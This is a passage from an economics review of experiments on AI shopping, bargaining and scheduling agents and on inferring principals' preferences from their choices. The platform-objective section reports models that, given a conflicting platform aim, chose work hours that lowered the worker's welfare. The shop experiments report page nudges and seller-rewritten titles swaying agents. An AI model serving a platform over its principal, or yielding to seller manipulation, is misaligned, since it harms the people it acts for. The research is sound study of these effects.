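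Prompts worked worst for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger prize, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller payment. Under the theory, their preference shouldn't change, because both chances have fallen to a quarter of what they were. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each subject. Each reversal was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the match rate of the agent given the prompt, and under 3 points for the agent given the choices. An analyst who relied on prompted agents would therefore have the least accurate data on people whose choices often violate the theory.

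The models also differed in how they acted when given a subject's prompt and past choices that pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. If a booking service switched from one model to the other, some customers' recorded choices would change even if their tastes and instructions stayed the same.

### How often people repeat their own choices

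No agent could match all of a person's choices, because people don't always choose the same way twice. Economists call this stochastic choice, and Ellis and Huang took five of their first 13 questions from an earlier experiment on it by Agranov and Ortoleva. But they changed the questions between rounds, so they couldn't measure how often their subjects would have made the same choice again. Some of the 26% of choices that the better agent missed may have been impossible to predict.

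Suppose that a subject picks her usual option with probability *q* each time a question comes up, whatever she picked before. The probability that she makes the same choice twice is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If a person choosing between two options independently picks her usual one with probability *q* each time, an agent that always picked that option would match her with probability *q*, the highest rate an agent could achieve on average. When *q* is 80%, two of her own choices match 68% of the time. An agent that matched 74% of her choices would therefore agree with her more often than her own choices agree with each other, but could still improve.

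In this model, an agent's maximum match rate is therefore at least as high as the person's repeat rate. How much higher depends on how her inconsistency is spread across questions. If she repeats 75% of her choices because she is slightly unreliable on every question, her *q* is about 85%, and an agent could match up to about 85% of her choices. If she is certain about half the questions and chooses at random on the other half, she also repeats 75% of her choices, but no agent could match more than 75% of them.

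A match rate also counts every miss equally. If a subject barely cares which of two lotteries she gets, she loses almost nothing when the agent picks the one she wouldn't have chosen. The agents in this experiment made most of their errors on the harder pairs, many of which had similar average payoffs, so the loss to subjects may have been much smaller than the 26% miss rate suggests. And if her 20% of unusual choices are mistakes, an agent that always picks her usual option serves her better than her own choices do, though it would look imperfect by Ellis and Huang's standard.

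Toubia and colleagues did measure how often people give the same answers when asked again. Their survey, described in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four waves. The last wave repeated 17 experimental tasks from the earlier ones, including a pricing study, according to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). The survey's main purpose is to help researchers build digital twins, which are language models that use what a person has already said to answer new questions as that person would.

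The best-known figure for digital twins also depends on repeat rates. Researchers at Stanford built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews. According to *Twin-2K-500*, these twins reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the twins would have got 68% right. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* makes the twins sound better than they are by describing them as 85% accurate and about as consistent as the people were. It also reports a correlation of 66% in economic games, against 80% on personality tests. The games are probably the better guide to how well a twin would do as a shopper.

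### Accurate answers about the wrong person

An agent that shops for someone has to predict what she would like. Researchers test this ability when they compare people with their digital twins, which aren't agents themselves because they answer questions and don't buy anything. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 survey and their twins. They compared 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and treated each person's own answer as the correct one.

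The twins had each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, yet they were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without that information. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. A correlation of that size means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

People's inconsistency can't explain a correlation this low. If the same people's answers on two occasions had a correlation of 0.5, a twin that gave each person's usual answer would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with their answers on either occasion, the square root of 0.5.

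Twins can have high average accuracy even when their answers don't correlate with those of the people they represent. Peng and colleagues define accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Suppose three people rate a product 3, 4 and 5 on that scale, and all their twins rate it 4. The average accuracy is 0.89, but the twins' answers contain no information about who likes the product more.

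For willingness to pay, this can produce a demand curve with the wrong shape. Suppose the agents of the five travellers who would pay up to $150, $130, $110, $95 and $80 for a room all use the average, $113. At a price of $100, all five agents book. The first three travellers gain $90 between them and the other two lose $25. At $120 nobody books, although two of the travellers would have gained $40 in total. An analyst who watched these agents at different prices would see five buyers at any price up to $113 and none above it. The agents' average valuation is correct, but the analyst would badly misjudge how demand responds to price.

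LLM digital twins that predict individuals poorly might still show how a group responds to a change. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) treats individual accuracy and group response as separate questions and tests both on 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 data. Twins may reproduce the average effect of a treatment, such as rewording a question, but how far they can replace missing human answers depends on whether each twin's answers track those of the person it represents.

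Shopping agents may also tend to converge. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people used a conversational shopping assistant and language models simulated the same customers. The simulated customers took about as many turns as the people, but 45% of their selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. An analyst who had only the simulated purchases would probably underestimate how much tastes vary.

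### One goal, many prompts

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same preferences and looked at what differences remained. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, one set for buying and one for selling. The buyer could get a car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade his in for $18,000, so they had $4,000 of surplus to divide if they agreed on a price in between. If they didn't agree, neither gained anything. Participants' bonuses rose with the surplus their agents won, and they could test their prompts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

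Each principal's true preference is therefore a number that the experimenters chose. If the agents had pursued that common goal equally well, outcomes would have differed only because language models behave somewhat randomly. Imas and colleagues found that outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves in the same setting, and that they depended a good deal on who had written the prompt. In Imas's slides on the experiment, participants' measured characteristics explain about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical summary of the text of their prompts explains 63%.

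eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, gives more detailed figures in its second-hand summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. The summary reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 bargained for themselves, that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents, and that who wrote the two prompts accounted for about 73% of the variation. eLLMo has a commercial interest in the finding that prompts matter.

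An analyst could easily mistake these differences for preferences. Suppose two buyers would each pay up to $22,000 for a car, but one's agent pays $19,000 and the other's pays $21,000. An analyst who used the prices to judge how much each buyer wanted the car would see a $2,000 difference in taste. She might even attribute it to gender or personality. Both helped predict the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from human bargaining, although the agents were never told about either. A table relating price to personality would look like a finding about demand, even though every buyer in the data valued the car equally.

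The prices are still good evidence of how much each buyer gained, because the experimenters know the value. The first gained $3,000 and the second $1,000. Imas and colleagues call the skill behind such differences machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's objective. In an ordinary market nobody has assigned the values, so an analyst who sees a high price can't tell whether the buyer values the good highly or writes poor prompts.

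In an international competition described by MIT Sloan, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. The resulting paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), reports that dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, while gratitude, a positive tone and asking questions were associated with reaching a deal and with better results. Two principals who want exactly the same thing could therefore leave quite different negotiating records if they chose different styles for their agents.

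A drawback of assigning the values is that the experimenters also decide what doesn't count. eLLMo reports that about 35% of the deals between people split the surplus equally, against about 14% of those between agents. The people may have feared that a greedier offer would fail, or they may have cared about being fair. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found signs of a concern for fairness in another trading game, where people seemed to follow unwritten rules about it. An agent that took $3,500 of the $4,000 may have misrepresented a participant who would have been ashamed to take that much, even though it maximised her bonus.

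Imas and colleagues found that agents made outcomes more varied, whereas the studies of digital twins and simulated shoppers found that models made people look more alike. These results are probably compatible. A digital twin has to predict a person's answers to one set of questions from their answers to another, and where it can't, it falls back on the model's defaults, which are the same for everyone. A bargaining agent has an explicit strategy to follow and doesn't feel the social pressure that draws people towards an even split. In a market with both kinds of delegation, agents' records could make people's tastes look more alike than they are and their willingness to pay look more varied.

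### Sixty-nine colleagues and a snowboard

Participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded their own possessions, so nobody had to assign values to the goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for a few minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

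Anthropic ran the same market four times, though only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the same people offered the same things each time, Anthropic could compare what the two models got for them.

Agents running Opus, the stronger model, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38, although the seller's and buyer's interview answers were the same in both cases. Anthropic cautions that it may have somewhat overestimated the price effects if Opus agents were also better at finding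 good opportunities, because it randomised the models but not the trades.

Some people told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant.

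Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with Imas and colleagues, who found that prompts mattered. Imas and colleagues also found little difference between models. The results on prompts may differ partly because Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, with only 69 people, while Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies and could test them first. Those participants also couldn't change the value of the car, whereas Anthropic's employees could express a tough attitude by naming a higher price. An analyst therefore can't treat the employees' asking prices simply as valuations. An extra $26 may partly reflect how attached a seller was to her things, but it also reflects where she wanted the haggling to start.

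One employee's agent bought him a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had judged his taste so accurately, but willingness to pay also depends on what a person already has. Suppose his first snowboard was worth $300 to him, a spare was worth $30, and the agent paid $100, assuming he had none. The recorded surplus would be $200, but he would actually have lost $70. An analyst who checked the purchase against the employee's shopping history would find a perfect match and might trust the agent more.

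Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The agent did what she asked, but someone who read the log as a record of her preferences would conclude that she was willing to pay at least $3 for ping-pong balls.

### Can people tell when an agent has served them badly?

Anthropic asked participants how fair their deals were, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People with Opus agents rated their satisfaction about 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

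Participants also ranked the four bundles their agents had bought and sold for them, before they knew which bundle was real. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

The evidence that people didn't notice a difference is weaker than it sounds. With 28 people, at least 20 would have to favour Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If 65% of people in general preferred their Opus bundle, a test of this size would detect that preference less than a third of the time. We might therefore expect a split of 17 to 11 even if people did notice somewhat.

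The 11 who preferred their Haiku bundle may also have been right. Each person made about three purchases and three sales in a run, so the price differences added up to roughly $15, which could easily matter less to someone than whether the agent had found the bicycle they wanted. An analyst interested in welfare might reasonably trust such a ranking over the prices, because the person is comparing everything they would get and give up. However, participants lost nothing by ranking carelessly, and some did not finish the survey.

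Ratings of single deals are weaker evidence. An average near 4 on the fairness scale could come from deals that were all fair, or from unfair deals that favored different sides. To see how much a weak agent had cost her, the woman whose bike sold for $38 would need to know about the $65 offer in another run, but an ordinary customer sees only one run. Customers also can't rate sales that their agents failed to make. A satisfaction survey would probably catch a mistake like the second snowboard, because the buyer would know he already had one. It is much less likely to reveal that an agent habitually pays a little too much or passes over things its principal would have liked.

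Asking simulated customers instead of real ones would not help much. In the shopping assistant study, the models' ratings were close to people's on most questions, but the models systematically underestimated how satisfied people were with the products they had chosen.

Ellis and Huang tested people's judgement of agents more directly. Before making their second set of choices, subjects decided whether an agent should choose for them based on their past choices or their prompt. Among those for whom one agent turned out to be better, 56% had picked it, which could reflect either chance or a modest ability to tell which was better. Most subjects (82%) picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor picks came mainly from mistaken expectations. Subjects who chose the prompt-based agent expected it to do better on average, but it did worse.

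People in a bargaining experiment also tended to prefer a form of help that benefited them less. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 participants trade coloured chips in groups of three. The experimenters assigned each player private values for the colours, so they knew exactly how much every trade was worth. In separate games, participants could use the same AI system as an adviser that suggested proposals, a coach that commented on their own proposals, or a delegate that played for them. Participants liked the adviser best (44%, against 19% for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains.

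The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own in every version of the game. But participants often changed or ignored the suggestions from the adviser and the coach, and those groups traded much as people do without help. Players who weren't using the delegate also benefited from it, gaining 21.6% more when someone else in their group used it.

People's corrections of their agents are uncertain evidence of what they prefer. In the chip game, participants who overrode the AI usually moved away from the goal that the experimenters had set. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to caution and social norms, which had no value in the game but may matter a great deal to someone trading with her colleagues. Similarly, a traveller who rejects the hotel her agent suggests might know something about her own tastes that the agent doesn't, or she might be mistakenly choosing a worse room.

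## Experiments on the agents alone

Researchers can also experiment without people, by giving an agent the same shopping task many times and changing only the page, the instructions or the model. If the purchase changes when the page does, the principal's tastes can't be the cause, because nothing about the principal has changed. It is much harder to tell whether anyone would be worse off, because these experiments have no real buyers.

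### Which tab came first

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 language models with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent reads it. In the main experiment, an agent opened two similar products from an online shop in separate tabs and put one in the cart. The instructions did not indicate what the buyer liked. The researchers varied which product, if either, carried an extra line such as "This product is a best seller!" They repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same rating, and again with the prices made equal as well. In all, they ran over 80,000 trials. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with their smaller versions, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and DeepSeek-R1.

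The table covers five of these models and a group of people. It shows how many percentage points the chance of choosing a product changed when the product came first, had the higher rating, cost less or carried the extra line (a nudge).

| | Came first | Higher rating | Cheaper | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
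| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Only the first column, which measures the effect of product order, covers something no buyer could care about. GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product almost every time, so an analyst could infer little from its purchases except the order of the tabs. Most models were sensitive to order when the products were alike. With ratings and prices equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 percentage points less likely to choose a product if it came first (roughly 26% of the time instead of 74%). GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant order effect on those pairs. Following the order may not harm the buyer when two products are equally good, because the agent has to break the tie somehow.

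The nudges are harder to judge because a principal might want her agent to take some of them into account, though Cherep and colleagues treat such responses as bias. The strongest nudge described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site, which is some evidence of quality. The second strongest, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", halves the price for anyone who wants two. For GPT-5, nudges seem to have worked largely as tie-breakers, since their effect was four times as large when ratings and prices were equal.

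The responses to price and rating look more like rules than trade-offs. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one. Yet in a separate test on six models, even doubling the price had only a modest effect, so the models seem to respond more to which product is cheaper than to how much cheaper it is. An agent like this has no stable willingness to pay. Suppose it always chooses the higher-rated of two kettles. If the better kettle costs at most $5 more in the data, the analyst will conclude that the buyer would pay at least $5 for the higher rating. If it sometimes costs $50 more, the analyst will conclude that the buyer would pay at least $50, even though the buyer and the agent are the same.

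The comparison with people comes from 30 participants who each made 50 of the same choices. Only their response to nudges was statistically significant. But an average over people with different tastes can hide strong individual responses. If six people in ten always bought the cheaper product and the other four always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be only 20 percentage points, even though price determined every choice. Asking one model the same question many times is more like asking one person, so some of the gap between agents and people probably reflects the variety of human tastes. Agents can also be less sensitive than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers, and found that a low rank reduced agents' chance of looking at a listing by less than it reduced people's.

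Adding a sentence about the buyer changed the models' choices a great deal. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the effect of the expert nudge nearly disappeared. When the models were told that the user valued such recommendations highly, they followed the nudge almost every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. Cherep and colleagues compare these profiles to switches. Someone who mentions a tight budget may still be glad to pay $3 more for a much better kettle, but her agent's purchases could suggest that she would not.

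### Pricing a badge or a place on the page

At equal prices, a model may choose the product with a strong nudge nearly every time, which makes it impossible to tell how strong the nudge is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure the strength in money instead. They show a model two matched products, add a sentence to one, and raise that product's price in steps until the model recommends it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. They ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, with models from the GPT-4o, Claude, Nova and Llama families. For each of six kinds of sentence, the models chose the product with the sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price.

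One of the largest premiums came from two ways of stating the same fact. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 in 10 returns it. The premium can't reflect a belief that one product is better, unless the model infers something from the seller's choice of words. An analyst who treated the choices as the buyer's own would conclude that the buyer was willing to pay more for one wording. Buecheler and colleagues advise against reading their figures as willingness to pay.

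They also warn that when the order of two products is randomised, a model that always picks the first one will choose each product half the time and so look indifferent between them.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) expresses the effect of a product's position on the page as an equivalent change in price. Its mock shop, ACES, displays eight products in two rows of four, and the agent must choose one using its judgment about "what would work well for a typical person". The researchers shuffled the products, attached badges at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a standard model of choice in which each product has a utility *U* and the chance of choosing it is proportional to exp(*U*). One term in *U* is β · ln(price), where β is negative.

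If a better position adds Δ*U*, the seller can multiply the price by a factor λ without losing sales, where

β · ln λ + Δ*U* = 0, so λ = exp(−Δ*U*/β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 and β was −1.623, which makes λ about 2.13. A stapler at $42.50 in the top row would therefore sell as well as the same stapler at $20 in the bottom row. The top row was worth a 91% higher price with GPT-4.1 but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, was worth 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures come from a fitted curve, and the price changes in the experiment were meant to be small enough not to transform the market, so the larger figures are probably extrapolations, but the top row's advantage is not in doubt. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle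 two.

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. The position effect also remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so it isn't caused by how the models read images.

In a few of the tests, the buyer's loss can be calculated. When eight listings differ only in price, any buyer should want the cheapest, whatever her tastes. GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time when the discount was small. If the discount was 1% on a $40 product, each miss would cost 40 cents, or less than 4 cents per purchase on average. Older models did worse. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest listing more than 63% of the time. Nobody can calculate the loss from the position effect this way, because products in the shop usually differ in ways that buyers value differently.

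An analyst would not have noticed any of this from the agents' sensitivity to price. Allouah and colleagues estimated elasticities of −1.6 to −2.2, which means that a 1% price rise reduced sales by about 2%, much as it does for brands that people buy for themselves. But the estimates depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the agents that the user was price sensitive and asked them to ignore position, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a sale by 81% with Claude Sonnet 4, 101% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% with GPT-4.1. A customer who gave these instructions would therefore appear to have a different demand curve depending on which company's model she used.

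Sellers can also influence agents' choices. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only the product's real features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect. However, a mousepad's new title raised its share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and an insignificant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A clearer title may help an agent understand the product, but it is hard to see why that information should matter so much more to one model's customers than to another's.

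### The same customers with a new model

Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time when the page showed eight fitness watches, and the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. An analyst who read these shares as customers' tastes would conclude that nobody wants an Amazon Basics stapler. Purchases were concentrated partly because every trial used the same request on behalf of the same typical person, so a decisive agent would buy the same stapler every time. Real customers would give their agents more varied instructions.

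During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Allouah and colleagues reran part of the experiment with the same products, prices and instructions. The Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25.1 points and that of a Kenmore washing machine by 25.6. The most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The new model favoured the top row, whereas the old one had slightly favoured the bottom.

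In a real market, the sales data would look as though customers had suddenly gone off the Fitbit Versa. Market shares depend on what customers want, on the menu and on the agents' execution rule. If the first two stay the same and the shares move, the execution rule must have moved them. Let *t* be the share that the watch would have if every customer got what she wanted, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be its shares before and after the update. Then

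|*s*₁ − *t*| + |*s*₂ − *t*| ≥ |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

With a shift of 25.1 points, at least one of the two shares must be wrong by 12.5 points or more, whatever *t* is, and both could be wrong by much more. A model update is therefore unusually direct evidence against reading shares as tastes, because the analyst can draw this conclusion without knowing anyone's preferences.

Random variation is an unlikely explanation. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, seven or eight weeks after the first run, and the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly, even though the model was still offered under the same name.

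One objection is that the new model might simply be better at working out what customers want. If so, the new shares are right but the old ones were wrong, and an analyst could not have known this before the update. A more serious objection is that the experiment has no customers whose wishes the agent could get right or wrong. The request specified almost nothing, and the update changed how the model filled in the rest. When requests named a brand or colour, or set a budget, the latest models made almost no errors, so an update would presumably change few of those purchases.

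Describing customers in more detail doesn't remove the problem, at least in simulations. *MatrAIx* (2026) used three models to simulate the same group of about 1,000 people making the same decisions. The share who chose a paid plan for Notion, a note-taking service, was 76% with GPT 5.5, 23% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. By the same inequality, at least one of these figures is wrong by 35 points or more as an estimate of what such people want. The models were closer on other questions, such as whether to take a graduate-level course, where the shares ranged from 34% to 48%. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 are the most recent models in any of these studies, though both are older than the leading models of December 2026.

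In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues report that newer models were better at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but still showed strong position effects that varied between providers and versions. A poster on the project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview among the models. Buyers may lose little even when the shares swing by 25 points. If two watches would suit most people equally well, a model update could swap their sales with hardly any effect on welfare.

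### When the platform has its own aims

An agent may also serve someone other than the buyer. Zhang and colleagues, who showed in theory that the same incomes can hide different welfare, also ran an experiment in which agents chose a worker's weekly hours. Each option listed the hours, the income after tax, the worker's unmet needs, her fatigue and a score combining these to measure how good the option was for her. The agents worked under one of four sets of instructions: a plain benchmark, one that cast the agent as a faithful assistant, and two that added a conflicting platform objective in a mild or an aggressive form. The experiment used five models, five income levels, three tax schedules and three settings for randomness, with 4,500 runs in total.

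The agents picked the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs under the faithful instructions and in 449 of 450 runs under the benchmark. Under the conflicting instructions, the models differed from one another, as the table shows for 720 runs of each.

| | Best option | Too many hours | Too few hours | Average loss of score | Average change in minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.1 | +2 |
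| DeepSeek | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1.7 | −4 |
| GLM | 88% | 3% | 9% | 16.0 | −42 |
| GPT-mini | 71% | 27% | 2% | 16.2 | +92 |
| Qwen | 69% | 18% | 13% | 15.4 | +9 |

Qwen departed from the best option in 31% of runs and lowered the worker's score by nearly as much as GPT-mini did. Because it sometimes chose too many hours and sometimes too few, it added only nine minutes a week on average, and an economist who looked only at that average would find almost nothing wrong. The models also changed hours for different workers. GLM made 55 of its 65 cuts in hours for the worker with the highest income, while GPT-mini mostly added hours for the two with the lowest.

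Correcting for the platform's aims would not have let an analyst recover the worker's interests from GPT-mini's choices. Only 18 of its 720 choices were the best option under the researchers' own weighting of the two goals, so the model was not striking the balance they had in mind, and it was not serving the worker faithfully either.

The models' perfect record under faithful instructions depended on their being shown the scores. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to rank the options. When the scores were shown, all 89 valid responses put the right option first. When the models were given only the formula and had to calculate the scores themselves, 26 of 90 responses did. Claude was right in all 18 of its responses, and the other four models were right in 8 of 72. With neither scores nor formula, 3 of 89 responses put the right option first. This is less of a failure,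 because the models could not have known how the researchers weighed income against fatigue.

Ordinary principals are in the last position or, at best, the middle one. A worker may be able to tell her agent that she minds evening shifts about twice as much as morning ones, but no one will give the agent a list of her welfare from each shift. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that models will follow a clear objective when they are told the welfare value of each option, but much weaker evidence that they would be faithful in a real job. The losses are in points on a scale that the researchers designed, and nobody knows what 16 points a week would be worth to a real worker.

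### Whose utility do consistent models maximise?

Other economists have tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT divided budgets in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others and food. GPT's choices were largely consistent with maximising some utility function, more so than those of people in a parallel experiment. This consistency hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness setting or gave GPT an age and gender, but it did depend on how they worded the question.

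Such tests need a way to tell near misses from serious failures. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the test to models' answers to a survey, explains that the usual method is to shrink the budgets until the contradictions disappear. The traveller whose hotel nights and dinners failed the test spent $250 each time, when the other bundle would have cost $200. With only 80% of her budget, neither purchase would have shown a strict preference, so her score is 0.8. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

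Later results are less uniform. Reusens and colleagues report that larger and more recent models show more stable preferences in dilemmas such as whether to wait longer for a discount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. Developers may also start to train models for consistency, as *Revealed Rationality* and *GARP-EFM* (2026) propose.

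In the experiment by Chen and colleagues there was no principal, so the utility function that fits the choices describes GPT. GPT doesn't eat, so its food preferences must come from training or from a guess about what people like. Part of the consistency may also come from training. In the standard method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a single score to all their comparisons. According to the survey, this assumes more consistency than Afriat's test requires. A model that learns to earn a high score is then maximising something like the combined preferences of the raters, who are unlikely to include the principal. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT's preferences varied less than people's. If thousands of customers used it without saying much about themselves, their purchases could be highly consistent and all reflect the same preferences.

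As earlier examples showed, an agent can pass the test while serving someone other than its principal, so a failure is often more informative than a pass. GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always takes the first product it sees, will choose one kettle over another and then choose the other when the tabs switch places. No ranking of kettles explains both purchases, so an analyst can disregard them without knowing anything about the principal.

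## Evidence from deployed bidding and shopping agents

Search engines sell advertising space by auction, and by 2015 most of the biggest advertisers already used software to bid. Each time someone searches, the search engine multiplies each bid by a score for the ad and ranks the ads by the result. An advertiser pays only if someone clicks, and then pays the lowest bid that would have kept its ad in the same position. Advertisers often do better by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so the bids alone don't show what they gain.

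Economists usually estimate the value of a click by assuming an equilibrium, in which every bidder responds as well as possible to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, doubt that bidders reach equilibrium when advertisers launch new campaigns every day and the search engine keeps running experiments. They assume only that a bidder has low regret, meaning it does not do much worse than if it had made the best single bid throughout. Software can meet this standard while it is still learning, and the analyst needn't know how it learns.

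The method has four steps:

1. Pick a bid *b* that the advertiser could have made throughout, and rerun the recorded auctions with it, leaving everyone else's bids as they were. Work out the change in the average number of clicks, Δ*P*(*b*), and in the average cost, Δ*C*(*b*).
2. If a click is worth *v* and the advertiser's regret is at most ε, switching to *b* can't have gained it more than ε. So *v* · Δ*P*(*b*) − Δ*C*(*b*) ≤ ε.
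3. Do the same for every other possible bid. Bids that would have brought more clicks put upper limits on *v*, and bids that would have brought fewer put lower limits on it.
4. Find the smallest ε for which some value of *v* meets all the limits. A larger ε allows a wider range of values.

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $150, so the extra clicks would have cost $2.50 each. A lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for $64, saving $1.80 for each click lost. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at between $1.80 and $2.50. If its regret could be as high as $10 a day, the range widens to between $1.30 and $3.00.

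Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed as often as several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. For each ad, they estimated the value of a click as the value that implied the least regret. About 30% of the ads in an account had almost no regret at that value. For the others, regret ranged fairly evenly up to about 40% of what the best single bid would have earned, perhaps because the software was still learning. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values. If those estimates are right, an analyst who treated a typical bid of $1.20 as the value of a click would underestimate that value by 80 cents.

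The estimates could also be wrong because the method assumes the advertiser wants profit. Suppose the advertiser in the example values a click at only $1 and has told its agent to get as many clicks as possible without paying more than they are worth in total. The agent will buy 100 clicks for $100, as before. The analyst will estimate the daily surplus at $80 to $150, when it is actually zero.

### A test with known values

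Nobody could check the Bing estimates because Microsoft didn't know what a click was worth to its advertisers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) used data from an experiment in which they had set the values themselves. The 120 participants bid in groups of five for advertising positions, in auctions that ran once a second for 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the players knew their value, and the other half had to work it out from their earnings. All the players could change their bids at any time, and they kept doing so to the end without settling into an equilibrium.

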